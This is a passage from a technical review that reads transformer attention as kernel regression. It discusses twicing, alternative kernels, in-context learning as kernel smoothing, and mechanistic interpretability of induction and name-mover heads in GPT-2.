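Twicing is an older remedy from the 1970s. It smooths the data, smooths the residuals that remain, and adds the second result to the first. For a smoother with matrix $A$ and values $V$, this gives

$$AV + A(V - AV) = (2A - A^2)V$$

In the opening regression example, the responses 1, 4 and 10 had fitted values of about 2.5, 6.1 and 6.7. Twicing changes these to about 1.4, 6.4 and 7.2. The first and last fitted values move closer to their responses, but the middle one moves slightly further away.

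Abdullaev and Nguyen (2025), in *Transformer Meets Twicing*, use $2A - A^2$ as the attention matrix. They prove that the corresponding kernel removes the $h^2$ term from the bias, though their formula for that term includes only curvature and omits design bias. When the queries and keys are the same points, a matrix argument covers both. If $m$ is the vector of true values, $A$ has bias $-(I-A)m$ and $2A - A^2$ has bias $-(I-A)^2m$. Away from the edges, applying $I - A$ twice instead of once reduces the bias from order $h^2$ to order $h^4$. At an edge, the bias stays of order $h$.

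Twicing also slows the loss of detail over several layers. If $A$ multiplies a pattern by $\lambda$, twicing multiplies it by $2\lambda - \lambda^2$, so a factor of 0.8 becomes 0.96. After six passes, 78% of the pattern remains instead of 26%.

Twicing attention is the only redesign here with a clear measurement of a fault in a standard trained model. Abdullaev and Nguyen measured the average cosine similarity between tokens in DeiT, an image classifier that treats patches of an image as tokens. The similarity rose with depth to just under 0.9 in the last layers, but stayed below 0.75 in the twicing version. This supports the diagnosis that tokens become too alike, but the measurement covers whole layers and doesn't show how much any one head contributed.

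The improvements from twicing are modest. On ImageNet, a standard image classification test, accuracy rose from 72.0% to 72.6%. On text from Wikipedia, perplexity fell from 37.51 to 36.69 for a model with 9.4 million parameters and from 26.17 to 25.65 for one with 21 million. When a language model trained with ordinary attention was fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews, it reached 78.34% accuracy with twicing and 77.78% without.

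They also expected lower bias to make models more robust. When they replaced 4% of the words in the test text with "AAA", twicing lowered perplexity by 0.71, slightly less than the 0.82 on clean text. In a model with linear attention, however, the reduction grew from 0.65 on clean text to 1.73 under this attack.

The theory assumes a symmetric kernel, which makes the eigenvalues of $A$ real. *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (2026) points out that symmetry requires equal query and key matrices, which limits what a transformer can express. Without symmetry, twicing may not restore detail. For example, the head that copies the previous token turns the values 1, 4, 10 and 12 into 1, 1, 4 and 10, and twicing changes these outputs to 1, 1, 7 and 16. The head hadn't smoothed anything, so the correction only adds differences between neighbouring tokens.

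Ordinary transformers already have some protection against over-smoothing, because they add each layer's input to its output. Abdullaev, Tkachenko and Nguyen (2025), in *Revisiting Transformers with Insights from Image Filtering and Boosting*, compare this to a way of keeping detail when filtering noisy images. They split each token vector into a clean signal and noise. Suppose attention multiplies the signal's length by $\alpha$ and the noise's length by $\gamma$, and the cosine between the old and new signals is at least $\beta$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both exceed $\gamma$, adding the input back raises the signal-to-noise ratio above the input's by a factor of at least

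$$\frac{\sqrt{1 + 2\alpha\beta + \alpha^2}}{1 + \gamma}$$

With $\alpha = 0.8$, $\beta = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, this equals 1.17. The sum can still be noisier than the attention output alone, but it keeps more of the original signal. For text, it isn't clear which part of a token's vector would count as noise.

### Changing the shape of the neighbourhood

The Nadaraya–Watson estimator can also be derived from densities. One estimates the joint density of keys and values and the density of the keys alone, and the ratio gives the mean value at each point. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, in *FourierFormer* (2022), start from this derivation. They argue that the Gaussian kernel behind attention has the same width in every direction, so it handles correlated coordinates poorly. Their replacement is

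$$\prod_{c=1}^{d}\left(\frac{\sin\big(R(q_c - k_c)\big)}{R(q_c - k_c)}\right)^{4}$$

where $c$ runs over the coordinates and $R$ is learned. The even power keeps the kernel non-negative, because negative density estimates could make training unstable. *Quasi Linear Kernel Attention with Infinite Capacity* (2026) reports similar trouble with the one kernel it tested that takes negative values.

In language models, the new kernel lowered test perplexity from 34.29 to 32.85 at the smaller size and from 29.60 to 28.01 at the larger. A DeiT with the new kernel reached 73.25% on ImageNet, compared with 72.23% for the standard version. All figures are averages over five runs.

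Nguyen and colleagues also found that the average distance between heads in the same layer of their trained language models was 6.20 with standard attention and 7.45 with the new kernel. They take the larger distance as a sign of less redundancy, but they didn't measure whether correlated coordinates had caused any problem in the standard heads.

I doubt that correlation explains the improvement. A standard head can already learn to stretch or rotate its neighbourhood, because multiplying the query and key matrices by the same matrix does this. The Fourier kernel is also a product of one factor per coordinate, like the Gaussian. The improvement may instead come from the kernel shrinking as a power of the distance in each coordinate rather than exponentially.

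*Elliptical Attention* (Nielsen, Abdullaev and colleagues, 2024) also changes the distance. It uses a Mahalanobis distance, $\sqrt{(q-k)^\top M (q-k)}$, which can weight differences in some directions more than in others. This gives each query an ellipsoidal neighbourhood that reaches further in directions relevant to the context. The stated aims are to prevent tokens from becoming alike and to reduce the effect of contaminated inputs. A fixed $M$ would add nothing that the query and key matrices couldn't learn, so any benefit has to come from adapting $M$ to the data or from making training easier.

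Robust kernel density estimation handles contaminated inputs more directly, by giving less weight to observations that lie far from the rest. Xing Han and colleagues applied it to transformers in 2023. Suppose an error changes the third value in the running example from 10 to 100, which raises the output from 2.5 to 11.5. Cutting that key's weight from 0.1 to 0.02 and rescaling the others lowers the output to 3.6. In text, though, the outlier may be a rare name that the model needs.

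### One bandwidth per head

Kundu, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Projection-Free Transformers via Gaussian Kernel Attention*, take the smoother view almost literally. They remove the query, key and value matrices and let each head average its own slice of the token vectors, with weights

$$A_{ij} \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x_i - x_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Apart from the output projection, each head learns only its bandwidth $\sigma$. This design tests how much of a transformer's performance depends on learned queries, keys and values, rather than repairing a known fault.

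On ImageNet, the smallest model reached 71.54% accuracy, compared with 72.2% for DeiT, and the two larger ones fell about 1.5 percentage points short. They had about a quarter fewer parameters. In language modelling, the loss was 0.819 bits per byte, compared with 0.788 for the standard model. This comparison is hard to interpret because the new model had 378 million parameters, compared with the standard model's 896 million, and used half the training compute.

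Here the bandwidth is a learned parameter, so an auditor can read it directly. In the smallest image model, the learned values run from about 2 to 16. If two unrelated tokens each have 64 coordinates in a head, and each coordinate has variance 1, their squared distance is about 128. At a bandwidth of 16, each token gives the other 78% as much weight as it gives itself, so the head is close to a plain average. At a bandwidth of 2, that ratio drops to about one ten-millionth.

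But these bandwidths describe a different kind of head, in which a token is always at distance zero from itself, so no other token can get more weight. Such a head can't copy the previous token, which ordinary heads do easily.

### Kernels that reach zero

Softmax gives every permitted key some weight, however badly it matches the query. Santos and colleagues study kernels that drop to exactly zero at a finite distance. The best known is the Epanechnikov kernel, which is proportional to $1 - \|u\|^2/h^2$ within a distance $h$ and zero beyond it. In classical theory, this kernel minimises a standard measure of average squared error.

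If queries and keys have length 1, then $\|k - q\|^2 = 2 - 2\,q\cdot k$, so an Epanechnikov weight is the dot product minus a constant, cut off at zero and rescaled. An existing alternative to softmax called sparsemax has the same form:

$$a_j = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\gamma} - \tau\right)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the temperature, and $\tau$ is the threshold that makes the weights sum to one. Matching the two formulas gives a bandwidth of $h = \sqrt{2 - 2\gamma\tau}$. Sparsemax attention is therefore Epanechnikov regression with a separate bandwidth for each query.

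For example, suppose $\gamma$ is 1 and the dot products are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. The threshold is 0.35, the weights are 0.55, 0.45 and 0, and the bandwidth is 1.14. If the third key moves closer and its dot product rises to 0.7, the weights become 0.43, 0.33 and 0.23 and the bandwidth shrinks to 1.03. The bandwidth adapts to how crowded the keys are but, unlike a cross-validated bandwidth, does not depend on the values. A fixed bandwidth would sometimes leave a query with no key in range, making the average zero divided by zero.

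Raising the Epanechnikov kernel to a power $r$ gives a smoother cut-off. Santos and colleagues prove that this kernel corresponds to the member of the $\alpha$-entmax family of weightings with $\alpha = 1 + 1/r$. As $r$ grows, the weighting approaches softmax and the kernel approaches the Gaussian. The table shows the weights that four members of the family give to the scores from the running example, 1.95, 0.69 and 0.

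| Weighting | Kernel | Power $r$ | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Gaussian | infinite | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 |
| 4/3-entmax | triweight | 3 | 0.83, 0.14, 0.02 |
| 1.5-entmax | biweight | 2 | 0.90, 0.10, 0 |
| Sparsemax | Epanechnikov | 1 | 1, 0, 0 |

Santos and colleagues tested these kernels in Memory Mosaics, which perform kernel regression by construction. At each position, the key summarises the current and earlier tokens, and the value also includes information from one step ahead. To predict, a memory unit finds earlier positions with similar keys and averages their values. It leaves out the current position because its value isn't known yet.

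This makes the average a prediction of the current position's own value, which becomes available one step later. A researcher could compute residuals and run cross-validation here, though neither has a counterpart in an ordinary head. Santos and colleagues instead report the performance of whole models.

On short children's stories, kernels with an adaptive bandwidth had a lower loss than the Gaussian kernel in models with one and eight layers. With 12 layers, nearly all the kernels did about equally well. In a second test, models had to infer the rules of artificial languages. With 1,000 training examples, accuracy was 94.2% for sparsemax, 93.9% for the Gaussian kernel and 54.5% for a standard transformer, so the architecture made a large difference and the choice of kernel made very little. With 40,000 examples, all three were within 0.1 points of each other.

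The kernel mattered more on long inputs. Models trained on sequences of up to 64 tokens had to recall stored pairs from longer sequences. The table gives the share of fully correct answers, averaged over training runs.

| Model | 16 times the training length | 64 times the training length |
|---|---|---|
| Memory Mosaics, Epanechnikov kernel | 86% | 31% |
| Memory Mosaics, Gaussian over the 32 nearest keys | 68% | 5% |
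| Standard transformer | 1% | 0% |

We would expect this if dilution were the problem, since additional keys outside the neighbourhood get no weight. However, the results varied a lot between runs. An Epanechnikov version with a fixed bandwidth also averaged 31% at the longest length, but its best run reached 94%. On sorting sequences twice the training length, 1.5-entmax averaged 39%, compared with 80% for the Gaussian over the 32 nearest keys. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and none of the experiments examined heads in an ordinary pretrained transformer.

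### What a better score proves

If a model improves after a redesign removes a fault, the fault may have been real, but the improvement could also come from the new attention formula changing how gradients flow, how much computation the model does or what its other layers learn. Three of the groups modified the smallest DeiT, so their ImageNet results are roughly comparable.

| Change to the smallest DeiT | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
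|---|---|
| Remove the value matrices | +1.3 |
| Use the Fourier kernel | +1.0 |
| Use twicing | +0.6 |
| Remove the query, key and value matrices and use a Gaussian kernel | −0.7 |

The largest improvement came from a control experiment by Kundu and colleagues that no smoothing theory had recommended. Their Gaussian version has equal width in every direction, the property Nguyen and colleagues blame, and no learned matrices to compensate, yet it loses less than a point. An improvement of about one point is therefore weak evidence for any particular diagnosis.

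The redesigned models also learn new weights, so their heads may do different things from the heads they replace. A more direct test would be to replace one head's $AV$ with $(2A - A^2)V$ in a pretrained model and leave everything else fixed. A drop in loss would be good evidence that the head had been smoothing away something useful. A rise would be ambiguous, because the later layers have adapted to the head's usual output.

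## Models that do kernel regression on examples in their input

Bias, standard errors and cross-validation don't apply to an ordinary attention head, because its average has no response to match and no true function to estimate. When the prompt is a small data set, there is both a response and a true function. In-context learning is a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its input, with no change to its weights, and some researchers think models do this by kernel regression.

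### A regression problem inside the prompt

In the standard experiment, researchers train a transformer on many small regression problems. Each prompt contains $n$ examples, $(x_1, y_1), \ldots, (x_n, y_n)$, and a new input $x_{n+1}$ whose response the model must predict. The function linking inputs to responses changes from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer it from the examples.

Collins, Parulekar and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Transformers*, study the simplest case, a single softmax head. Each token holds an input and its response, with a zero in place of the missing response. The head compares tokens by their inputs alone and averages only their responses, so its prediction is

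$$\hat y = \frac{\sum_i y_i \exp(x_i^\top M x_{n+1})}{\sum_i \exp(x_i^\top M x_{n+1})}$$

where $M$ is the product of the key and query matrices. If every input has length 1 and $M$ is a positive number $w$ times the identity matrix, this is exactly Gaussian kernel regression with bandwidth $1/\sqrt w$. The bandwidth is a distance between inputs, and it doesn't depend on the coordinates of the queries and keys, because changing those coordinates leaves $M$ the same.

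Suppose the prompt contains the three observations from the opening example, and the head gives them weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for a new input at 0. If the responses come from the line $1 + 3x$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 2, the true value at 0 is 1 and the expected estimate is 2.54, so the bias is 1.54. The estimate has a variance of $0.54 \times 4 = 2.16$ and a standard error of about 1.5.

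Leave-one-out cross-validation works too, because the prompt contains the responses. For a single head like this one, the shortcut of dividing each residual by $1 - S_{ii}$ gives the exact leave-one-out residual. In a deeper model, earlier layers can mix the responses into the queries and keys. The weights then depend on the responses, so the variance formula and the shortcut are no longer exact. An auditor can still remove each example in turn and rerun the model.

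### How pretraining sets the bandwidth

Collins and colleagues prove that the best bandwidth for this head depends on how steep the pretraining functions are and how noisy their responses are. Let $L$ be the steepest slope that the functions can have, let $\sigma^2$ be the noise variance, and define $\Lambda = nL^2/\sigma^2$. For functions in $d$ dimensions made of two linear pieces that meet at a kink, the value of $w$ that minimises the pretraining loss lies between constant multiples of

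$$\Lambda^{1/(d+2)} \quad \text{and} \quad \Lambda^{2/(d+2)}$$

A larger $w$ means a narrower window, so the window should narrow when the functions are steeper or there are more examples, and widen when there is more noise to average out. The bounds leave the size of the effect uncertain. In five dimensions, if $w$ followed a power law within these bounds, doubling the steepest slope would reduce the bandwidth by between 9% and 18%.

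The proof assumes that the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere or a stretched sphere, with noise variance in a certain range. It also assumes an unlimited supply of pretraining tasks with the same $L$ and $\sigma$. It locates the minimum of the loss but doesn't show that training reaches it. In five-dimensional experiments, $M$ did grow larger for steeper functions and longer prompts, and it grew more slowly with more noise. The same happened with cosine functions, which the theorem doesn't cover.

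A more important limit is that this head can do little except kernel regression, because its softmax weights are positive and its values are just the responses. The theorem gives the bandwidth the head should learn, but it can't show whether a less constrained model would learn kernel regression.

After pretraining, $M$ stays fixed, so the head can't adjust its bandwidth to each data set as a statistician would. Collins and colleagues tested how this affects accuracy, using 200 examples per prompt. They pretrained heads on linear, kinked and cosine functions with the same maximum slope, and the heads did about equally well on one another's tasks. In a second test, on cosine functions, heads pretrained on cosines a tenth or ten times as steep did much worse than a head pretrained on functions as steep as the test functions. The paper's text and caption differ on whether this matching head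 was pretrained on linear or cosine functions, but the earlier comparisons suggest that this made little difference.

Cross-validation could show whether a head's window is too wide or too narrow for a prompt, using only the prompt itself. An auditor could multiply the head's scores by several factors and calculate the leave-one-out error for each. A much lower error at a factor other than 1 would indicate a mismatch.

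Pretraining can also make the head ignore some directions in the input space. Suppose the responses depend on only a few directions. Collins and colleagues prove that the best $M$ then gives the other directions no weight, even if the inputs vary far more along them. The proof covers linear functions and requires either noise-free responses or prompts with only two examples. It also restricts $M$ to symmetric matrices of limited size in the relevant directions.

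The experiments used 50 slightly noisy examples in ten dimensions, only two of which affected the output. Softmax heads learned to ignore the other eight for linear, squared and cosine functions. Linear attention heads, which use the scores directly as weights, learned no useful structure. They also can't learn a bandwidth, because multiplying $M$ by a constant multiplies all their weights by that constant.

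### Comparing trained attention with a Gaussian kernel

Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025) study whole transformers in *Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds*. They first construct a five-layer transformer that performs Gaussian kernel regression exactly. Its first four layers compute the squared distance from the new input to each example, and the last uses these distances as attention scores. The key-length multiplier disappears because the earlier layers compute the squares that a single head can't. The construction is large, allowing 96 heads in each layer for 32 examples in three dimensions.

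A construction shows only that suitable weights for kernel regression exist, which is weak evidence of what a trained model does. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) makes this evidence look even weaker by proving that a transformer can approximate the Nadaraya–Watson estimator without any training, given a suitable prompt and a full-rank condition on its attention matrices.

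Shen and colleagues also trained transformers on 50,000 regression tasks with inputs on a sphere. For 5,000 new prompts, they compared the last layer's attention scores with a Gaussian kernel of the distance between the new input and each example.

| Examples in the prompt | Average correlation | Prompts with a positive correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.86 | 92% |
| 8 | 0.75 | 92% |
| 16 | 0.69 | 95% |
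| 32 | 0.67 | not reported |

The published histograms leave out negative values, and most of the correlations they show are near 0.8. The highest average, for prompts with four examples, is the least informative because four points often line up by chance. If the scores were normally distributed and unrelated to distance, one in ten of these prompts would still have a correlation above 0.8. The result for 32 examples is better evidence that nearby examples get more attention.

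The comparison used the same bandwidth at every prompt length, although the theory of Collins and colleagues predicts a narrower window for longer prompts. Part of the fall in correlation could therefore come from comparing the scores with a Gaussian of the wrong width. Fitting a bandwidth at each length would test this.

Shen and colleagues also gave GPT-2 five sentences and plotted the attention scores of one head in its last layer, sorted from highest to lowest. These plots are not evidence that GPT-2 performs kernel regression. The curves slope down like a kernel, but so would any scores sorted this way, and the plots include no distances to compare with the scores.

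### Reconstructing a language model's answers

Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, looked for kernel regression in GPT-J, an open language model with six billion parameters trained only on ordinary text. Their theory treats that text as the output of many hidden Markov models, in which an unobserved state changes at random and produces the words. Under this assumption, the ideal prediction from $n$ labelled examples approaches a weighted vote over their labels as $n$ grows, though an error remains if the task differs from the training text. The weights come from a dot product, whereas attention uses its exponential, and Han and colleagues call the match with attention a loose analogy.

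In the main experiment, each prompt contained film reviews labelled by sentiment, followed by a new review. For each of the 16 heads in each of GPT-J's 28 layers, Han and colleagues took the largest attention weight that the last token gave to any part of each example. They used these weights in a vote over the labels and compared the winner with GPT-J's own answer.

The best head, in layer 17, matched GPT-J's answer on 89.2% of the reviews and the correct answer on 86.4%. The other successful heads were in layers 16 to 21. GPT-J was itself right on 89.6% of the reviews, and two classifiers with these accuracies would agree 79% of the time on a two-way choice even if their errors were independent. The extra ten percentage points suggest a real connection, though Han and colleagues chose the best of 448 heads, which may have inflated the agreement.

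Across six tasks, the best head for each task reproduced between 63% and 86% of GPT-J's answers. A single head used for all six reproduced between 62% and 82%. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the vote from the best head was 97.4% accurate, while GPT-J was only 38.3% accurate. A flaw in the evaluation seems more likely than such a large hidden ability.

Han and colleagues also proposed that the weights measure how similar GPT-J's next-word predictions are after each of two texts on its own. This similarity correlated only weakly with attention, although the correlations tended to be stronger in the heads that reconstructed answers well. They suggest that next-word predictions lose some of the information that the heads use. We therefore know the weights but not the kernel that produced them.

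Linear probes could recover each example's label from value vectors near the label, and GPT-J's prediction for the example from the keys there. The information needed for kernel regression was therefore available at those positions. But GPT-J could also have classified the new review in earlier layers, and the head could then have attended to examples with the same label. In that case, the head's attention-weighted average of the labels would match GPT-J's answer without having produced it. Removing the head would help distinguish these possibilities, but the experiments did not test this.

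Two facts about language models also don't fit a weighted vote. Changing the order of the examples can change the answer, whereas a kernel average ignores order. Models can also do well when the examples have random labels, which should mislead a vote. Han and colleagues acknowledge both problems and think the model's other abilities contribute. They gave the revised paper a more cautious title, *Understanding Emergent In-Context Learning from a Kernel Regression Perspective* (2025).

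### A table model with an explicit kernel

Some models perform kernel regression by design, so researchers don't need to infer it from attention. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, modified TabICL, a transformer that takes a table of labelled rows as input and predicts the label of a new row. TabICL turns the new row into a vector, called an embedding, and passes it to a small neural network that makes the prediction. The modified model, KernelICL, replaces this network with a Nadaraya–Watson average of the labels in the table, which weights each label according to how close its row's embedding is to the new row's.

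These distances make sense only if a row gets the same embedding whether it is a new row or a training row. TabICL processes the two differently, so KernelICL runs the training rows through the last stage again as if they were new. With a Gaussian kernel, this raised accuracy from 82.44% with separate embeddings to 82.87%.

Miftachov and colleagues tested the model on 55 two-class data sets. The spread in the table is the exponential of entropy, as a percentage of the number of training rows.

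| Last step | Accuracy | Spread of weights |
|---|---|---|
| TabICL's own network | 83.05% | – |
| Neural network with KernelICL's extra training | 82.91% | – |
| Exponentiated dot product | 82.88% | 28.8% |
| Gaussian kernel | 82.87% | 28.6% |
| Nearest neighbours, number set by cross-validation | 82.79% | 11.9% |
| Five nearest neighbours | 81.28% | 0.28% |

The second row is the fairest comparison because that model had the same extra training. The Gaussian kernel's accuracy was only 0.04 percentage points lower than that model's. The loss in accuracy is larger if people want to check the evidence for a prediction themselves. With 10,000 training rows, a spread of 28.6% is equivalent to 2,860 equally weighted rows, far too many to examine. Using five neighbours makes the evidence easy to examine but lowers accuracy by 1.6 points.

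KernelICL's learned distances make a small neighbourhood more useful for prediction. On a diabetes data set with 154 test patients, predictions from five neighbours were 75.3% accurate with KernelICL's embeddings and 68.8% accurate with the original measurements, a difference of ten patients. KernelICL's neighbours were especially close in glucose and body mass index, two major risk factors. Training seems to have made some directions affect the distance more than others, as in the theory of Collins and colleagues.

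A later workshop version, *Inspectable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Learning* (2026), describes a 67-year-old patient whom the model wrongly classified as diabetic. The three neighbours all had diabetes and similar glucose levels, but two were only 39 and 55. A doctor could use these details to judge whether the comparison was fair.

The final layer's weights give the effective number of rows behind a prediction and each label's leverage on it, and the deletion formula gives the effect of dropping a row from the average. Since the labels are known, cross-validation can choose the bandwidth. Choosing it this way improved the Gaussian version by only 0.06 points and increased the average running time from 2 to 43 seconds, but it improved the nearest-neighbour version by 1.5 points.

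These readings hold only while the embeddings stay fixed. TabICL uses the training labels to compute the embeddings, so changing one label can change every weight, and removing a row can change the embeddings of all the others. The leave-one-out shortcut is especially risky because when KernelICL processes a training row as if it were new, the labelled copy is still in the table, so the embedding may already contain the label. A valid test has to remove the row and rerun the whole model. The workshop version claims only "prediction-layer inspectability", which fits this limit better than the original claim of interpretability.

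### Gradient descent, ridge regression and task vectors

Other researchers think that transformers use the examples to fit a model instead of averaging their labels. One candidate is gradient descent. If a linear model starts with all its coefficients at zero, one step with learning rate $\eta$ gives the prediction

$$\hat y = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_{n+1})$$

Linear attention can compute this sum directly. Collins and colleagues summarise proofs that, for linear tasks, a stack of linear attention layers can minimise the pretraining loss by performing one adjusted gradient step per layer. Those proofs don't cover softmax attention or nonlinear tasks.

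Ridge regression is another candidate, and the DETAIL method for scoring examples in a prompt assumes something like it. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026), a review, describes research in which transformers trained on simple regression tasks learned ridge or kernel regression without explicit instruction. The model may instead condense the examples into a task vector, which identifies the task and triggers a skill the model already has.

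To see how these accounts differ, suppose the examples have inputs −1, 0 and 1 and responses −2, 0 and 2, and the new input is 3. The table gives each example's leverage on the prediction.

| Method | Leverage of the three examples | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian kernel, bandwidth 1 | 0.00, 0.08, 0.92 | 1.84 |
| One gradient step, learning rate 1 | −1, 0, 1 | 4 |
| Ridge regression, penalty 0.5 | −1.2, 0, 1.2 | 4.8 |

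A kernel average can't exceed the highest response, which is 2, and its leverages can't be negative. The fitted models can extrapolate, and they give the example on the far side a negative leverage. A model that identified the task as "double the input" would predict 6, and slightly changing one response would hardly affect its prediction. Adding a fourth example at 2 distinguishes gradient descent from ridge regression. The leverage of the example at 1 falls to 0.75 for the gradient step and to 0.46 for ridge regression, which accounts for how the inputs overlap.

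An auditor can measure these leverages in any model by slightly changing one response at a time and rerunning the model. The leverages distinguish the accounts much better than a correlation with a Gaussian kernel does. On a sphere with evenly spread points, the dot product that gradient descent uses correlates at about 0.90 with the Gaussian kernel that Shen and colleagues used, so a correlation of 0.67 or even 0.86 is compatible with either account.

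Kernel averaging and gradient descent can also occur in the same model. He, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained multi-head softmax models on linear tasks in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*. After training, the heads' scores had similar scales, some positive and some negative, and their output weights summed to about zero. Each head computed a kernel average, and the model subtracted some of these averages from others.

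In the example above, suppose one head uses scores of $0.1\,x_i x_{n+1}$ and another uses the same scores with the sign reversed. Their averages are 0.394 and −0.394. With output weights of 5 and −5, the layer predicts 3.94, close to the 4 from a gradient step. The examples' leverages are −0.99, 0 and 0.99. Someone auditing either head alone would correctly call it a kernel smoother, but the layer as a whole behaves like gradient descent.

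The evidence from language models is less clear. Sensitivity to the order of examples counts against kernel averaging, but also against ridge regression and ordinary gradient descent, since none of them depends on order. Success with random labels fits task vectors best, because the examples can still reveal what the task is. In 2023, Roee Hendel and colleagues inserted a vector from a run with examples into a run without them, and the model could still perform the task. A vector can therefore carry the task, but heads might have built that vector by averaging over the examples.

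A more direct test of Han and colleagues' account would be to block the last token's attention to the example labels in layers 16 to 21 of GPT-J. The answers should get much worse if those layers compute them by a weighted vote over the labels, but most should be unaffected if an earlier layer has already formed a task vector.

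## What mechanistic interpretability finds in the same heads

Blocking attention between chosen tokens, the test suggested above for GPT-J, is a standard experiment in mechanistic interpretability. Researchers in this field try to work out which algorithms a trained network has learned. For an attention head, they want to know which tokens it matches, what it writes when it finds a match and which later parts of the model use the result. They can't answer these questions with measures of spread, even for a head that attends to a single token.

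### Two heads with the same spread

Suppose a text consists of the tokens A B C A. At the last A, an induction head attends to B, the token that followed the earlier A, and raises the probability that B comes next. A duplicate-token head attends to the earlier A and passes on the fact that this token has appeared before. In idealised form, their weights for the last A are

$$(0,\ 1,\ 0,\ 0) \qquad \text{and} \qquad (1,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0)$$

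Both rows have an entropy of 0 and an effective number of keys of 1, and in both a single key holds 90% of the weight.

The measures must agree because, as in the earlier example of shuffled weights, they ignore the order of the keys. Let $\pi$ be any reordering of the $n$ keys in a row, and let $g$ be any function of a single weight. Then

$$\sum_{j=1}^n g(a_{\pi(j)}) = \sum_{j=1}^n g(a_j)$$

since both sides add up the same terms. Setting $g(a) = a^2$ covers the effective number, and $g(a) = -a\ln a$ covers entropy. The 90% count starts by sorting the weights, so their original order can't affect it either. No measure of this kind can identify which key received the most weight, let alone which property of that key the head matched.

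Even the full row can be ambiguous. A head that always attends to the first token, as many attention-sink heads nearly do, has the same row here as the duplicate-token head. A head that always attends two tokens back has the same row as the induction head. An auditor needs other texts or the head's weights to tell these heads apart.

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found both kinds of head in GPT-2 small. They gave the model unfinished sentences about two people, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend mainly to the first "John", and induction heads attend to the word after it, "went". Both kinds of head signal that John is a repeated name. Other heads use this signal to shift the attention of the "name mover" heads away from "John", so the name movers copy "Mary" into the prediction.

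### Reading the QK and OV circuits

A head's four matrices affect the rest of the model only through two products. With $x_i$ as the residual stream at token $i$, the score and the contribution of token $j$ to the output are

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt d}, \quad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K \qquad\qquad A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \quad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues introduced the names QK circuit, for the part of a head that determines where it attends, and OV circuit, for the part that determines what it writes. Distances between queries and keys are arbitrary because they depend on the choice of coordinates, but the QK circuit's matrix, $W_{QK}$, stays the same when those coordinates change. With rotary position embedding, $W_{QK}$ is different for each offset between token positions.

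The two heads in the example differ in their QK circuits. Suppose an earlier head has copied each token's predecessor into that token's residual stream, so every position holds information about both its own token and the one before it.

| Position | Own token | Previous token | Matches the induction head's query | Matches the duplicate-token head's query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | no | yes |
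| 2 | B | A | yes | no |
| 3 | C | B | no | no |
| 4 | A | C | no | yes |

The induction head's $W_{QK}$ gives a high score when the query's own token equals the key's previous token, which is true only at position 2. The duplicate-token head's $W_{QK}$ compares the query's own token with the key's own token. The last A also matches itself, so this head needs a positional term that lowers the score of the current position.

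Elhage and colleagues found the induction mechanism in a two-layer model without feed-forward layers. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues studied it in larger models, using repeated strings of random tokens to identify induction heads. They found that these heads form during a short period of training when models also become much better at using earlier text.

The OV circuit is often easier to read. Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name, after the first feed-forward layer, and multiplied it by a head's $W_{OV}$, then by the matrix that turns residual streams into scores for the next token. This simulates a head that puts all its attention on that name. For the three main name mover heads, the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, called "negative name movers", attended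 to names in a similar way but lowered the names' scores, so they could have the same attention weights as name movers and push the prediction in the opposite direction.

### Finding connections from weights alone

Weights can also suggest which heads work together. In GPT-2 small, each head writes to a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional residual stream. If a later head's query matrix reads from many of the same directions, the earlier head can affect where the later one attends. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, measure this overlap as

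$$\mathrm{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2\theta_i$$

where the $\theta_i$ are the principal angles between the two subspaces. If the subspaces share ten perpendicular directions and are otherwise perpendicular to each other, the projection kernel is 10. Two random subspaces of this size have an average overlap of $64^2/768$, or about 5.3.

Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked pairs of heads by this overlap and checked whether the top pairs contained heads that researchers had already labelled, mostly in the study of names. They scored the rankings by the area under the precision–recall curve. A quarter of the 144 heads had labels, so a random ranking would score about 0.25.

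| Model | Projection kernel | Composition Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.395 | 0.265 |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.268 | 0.141 |
| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct | 0.251 | 0.190 |

The Composition Score, an earlier measure from Elhage and colleagues, gives more influence to the directions in which a head's weights are largest. The projection kernel did better on average in all three models, but not for every type of connection. For links from one head's output to another's values in GPT-2, the projection kernel scored 0.289, while a measure based on aligning the two weight matrices scored 0.428.

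The rankings also showed that head 7 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small overlapped strongly with many other heads. Yamagiwa and colleagues then looked at its attention patterns and found that each token mostly attends to itself. The trace of the attention matrix is a poor measure of how varied most heads' outputs are, but it would easily identify this head.

As they acknowledge, overlap doesn't identify what a head does, and it can miss known connections. In the name circuit, for instance, duplicate-token and induction heads supply the signal that a later head uses to suppress the repeated name, but the overlap between their outputs and that head's keys is too small to stand out.

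### Tracing attention to pairs of features

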